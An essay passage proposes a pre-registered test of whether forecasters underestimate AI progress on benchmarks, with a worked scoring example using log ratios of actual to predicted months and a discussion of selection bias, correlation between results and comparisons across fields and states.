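People who argue from the benchmarks on which AI improved fastest are selecting on the outcome. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl illustrated rapid progress with three tests. Since about the start of that year, the best scores had risen from 5 to 25 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, from 10 to 25 percent on FrontierMath, and from 75 to 85 percent on a test of advanced science. They acknowledged that answers in these fields are easy to check. The examples are a reasonable way to alert policymakers, but they cannot show that forecasters underestimate AI, because anyone illustrating rapid progress would leave out tests on which scores had barely moved. A sceptic who lists only unsolved benchmarks also selects on the outcome, in the opposite direction.

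A fairer test would register forecasts for every benchmark at its launch. The organisers could start from a published list, such as the benchmarks Epoch AI tracks. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 additions to that list, after nine the month before. But Epoch may prefer benchmarks that already attract attention, so it would be better to include every benchmark published in a given period, or a random sample of them. The organisers would set each target by the same rule, such as 80 percent correct, and ask forecasters within how many months AI has an even chance of reaching it.

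Each forecast's score is the log ratio of actual to predicted months, so if AI reaches a target in 12 months and the forecast was 24, the score is −0.69. Fewer months means faster progress, so a negative score means that forecasters underestimated AI, whereas for missile counts it meant an overestimate.

Suppose forecasters expect 24 months for each of 20 benchmarks, and the organisers follow them all for 36 months.

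| Target reached | Benchmarks | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| After 12 months | 5 | −0.69 |
| After 24 months | 10 | 0 |
| Not within 36 months | 5 | Above +0.41 |

A writer who cited only the first five targets could report that AI took half the expected time. The average for the 15 targets reached is −0.23, which corresponds to AI needing about a fifth less time than forecast. But the median for all 20 is 0 no matter when AI reaches the last five, so the typical forecast was right. The organisers would also have to keep testing new models on every benchmark themselves, because developers lose interest in some tests and a target can seem out of reach because nobody has tried it recently.

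If forecasters are unbiased, AI should reach about half of the targets earlier than they predicted. If 30 benchmarks were independent, 21 early results would be good evidence of underestimation, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, only about 4 percent of the time. But one new model can reach many targets at once. If the correlation between results is 0.3, 30 benchmarks launched in the same year contain about as much information as three independent ones. The test would therefore have to run for many years and include fields such as robotics, where progress depends less on language models.

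A median error clearly below zero for most launch years and most fields would be evidence of systematic underestimation. A median close to zero, with a margin of error too small to hide a large bias, would be evidence against it, as would errors that changed direction from year to year, like those in the forecasts of Soviet missiles. If forecasts were too low only for benchmarks launched shortly before progress sped up, the better explanation would be that forecasters adjusted slowly. If they were too low for benchmarks but not for practical work, forecasters would have underestimated test scores rather than AI's usefulness.

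The organisers could also compare forecasts of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, with forecasts of harmless ones, such as translation. If both were too low by the same amount, the error would be unrelated to threats. Only a larger error for the dangerous abilities would resemble underestimating an adversary.

The same method would work for rival states. Each time an American model set a record, forecasters could register how many months they expected a Chinese model to take to match it. If records continued at the pace of the past two years, this would give about seven forecasts a year to score.
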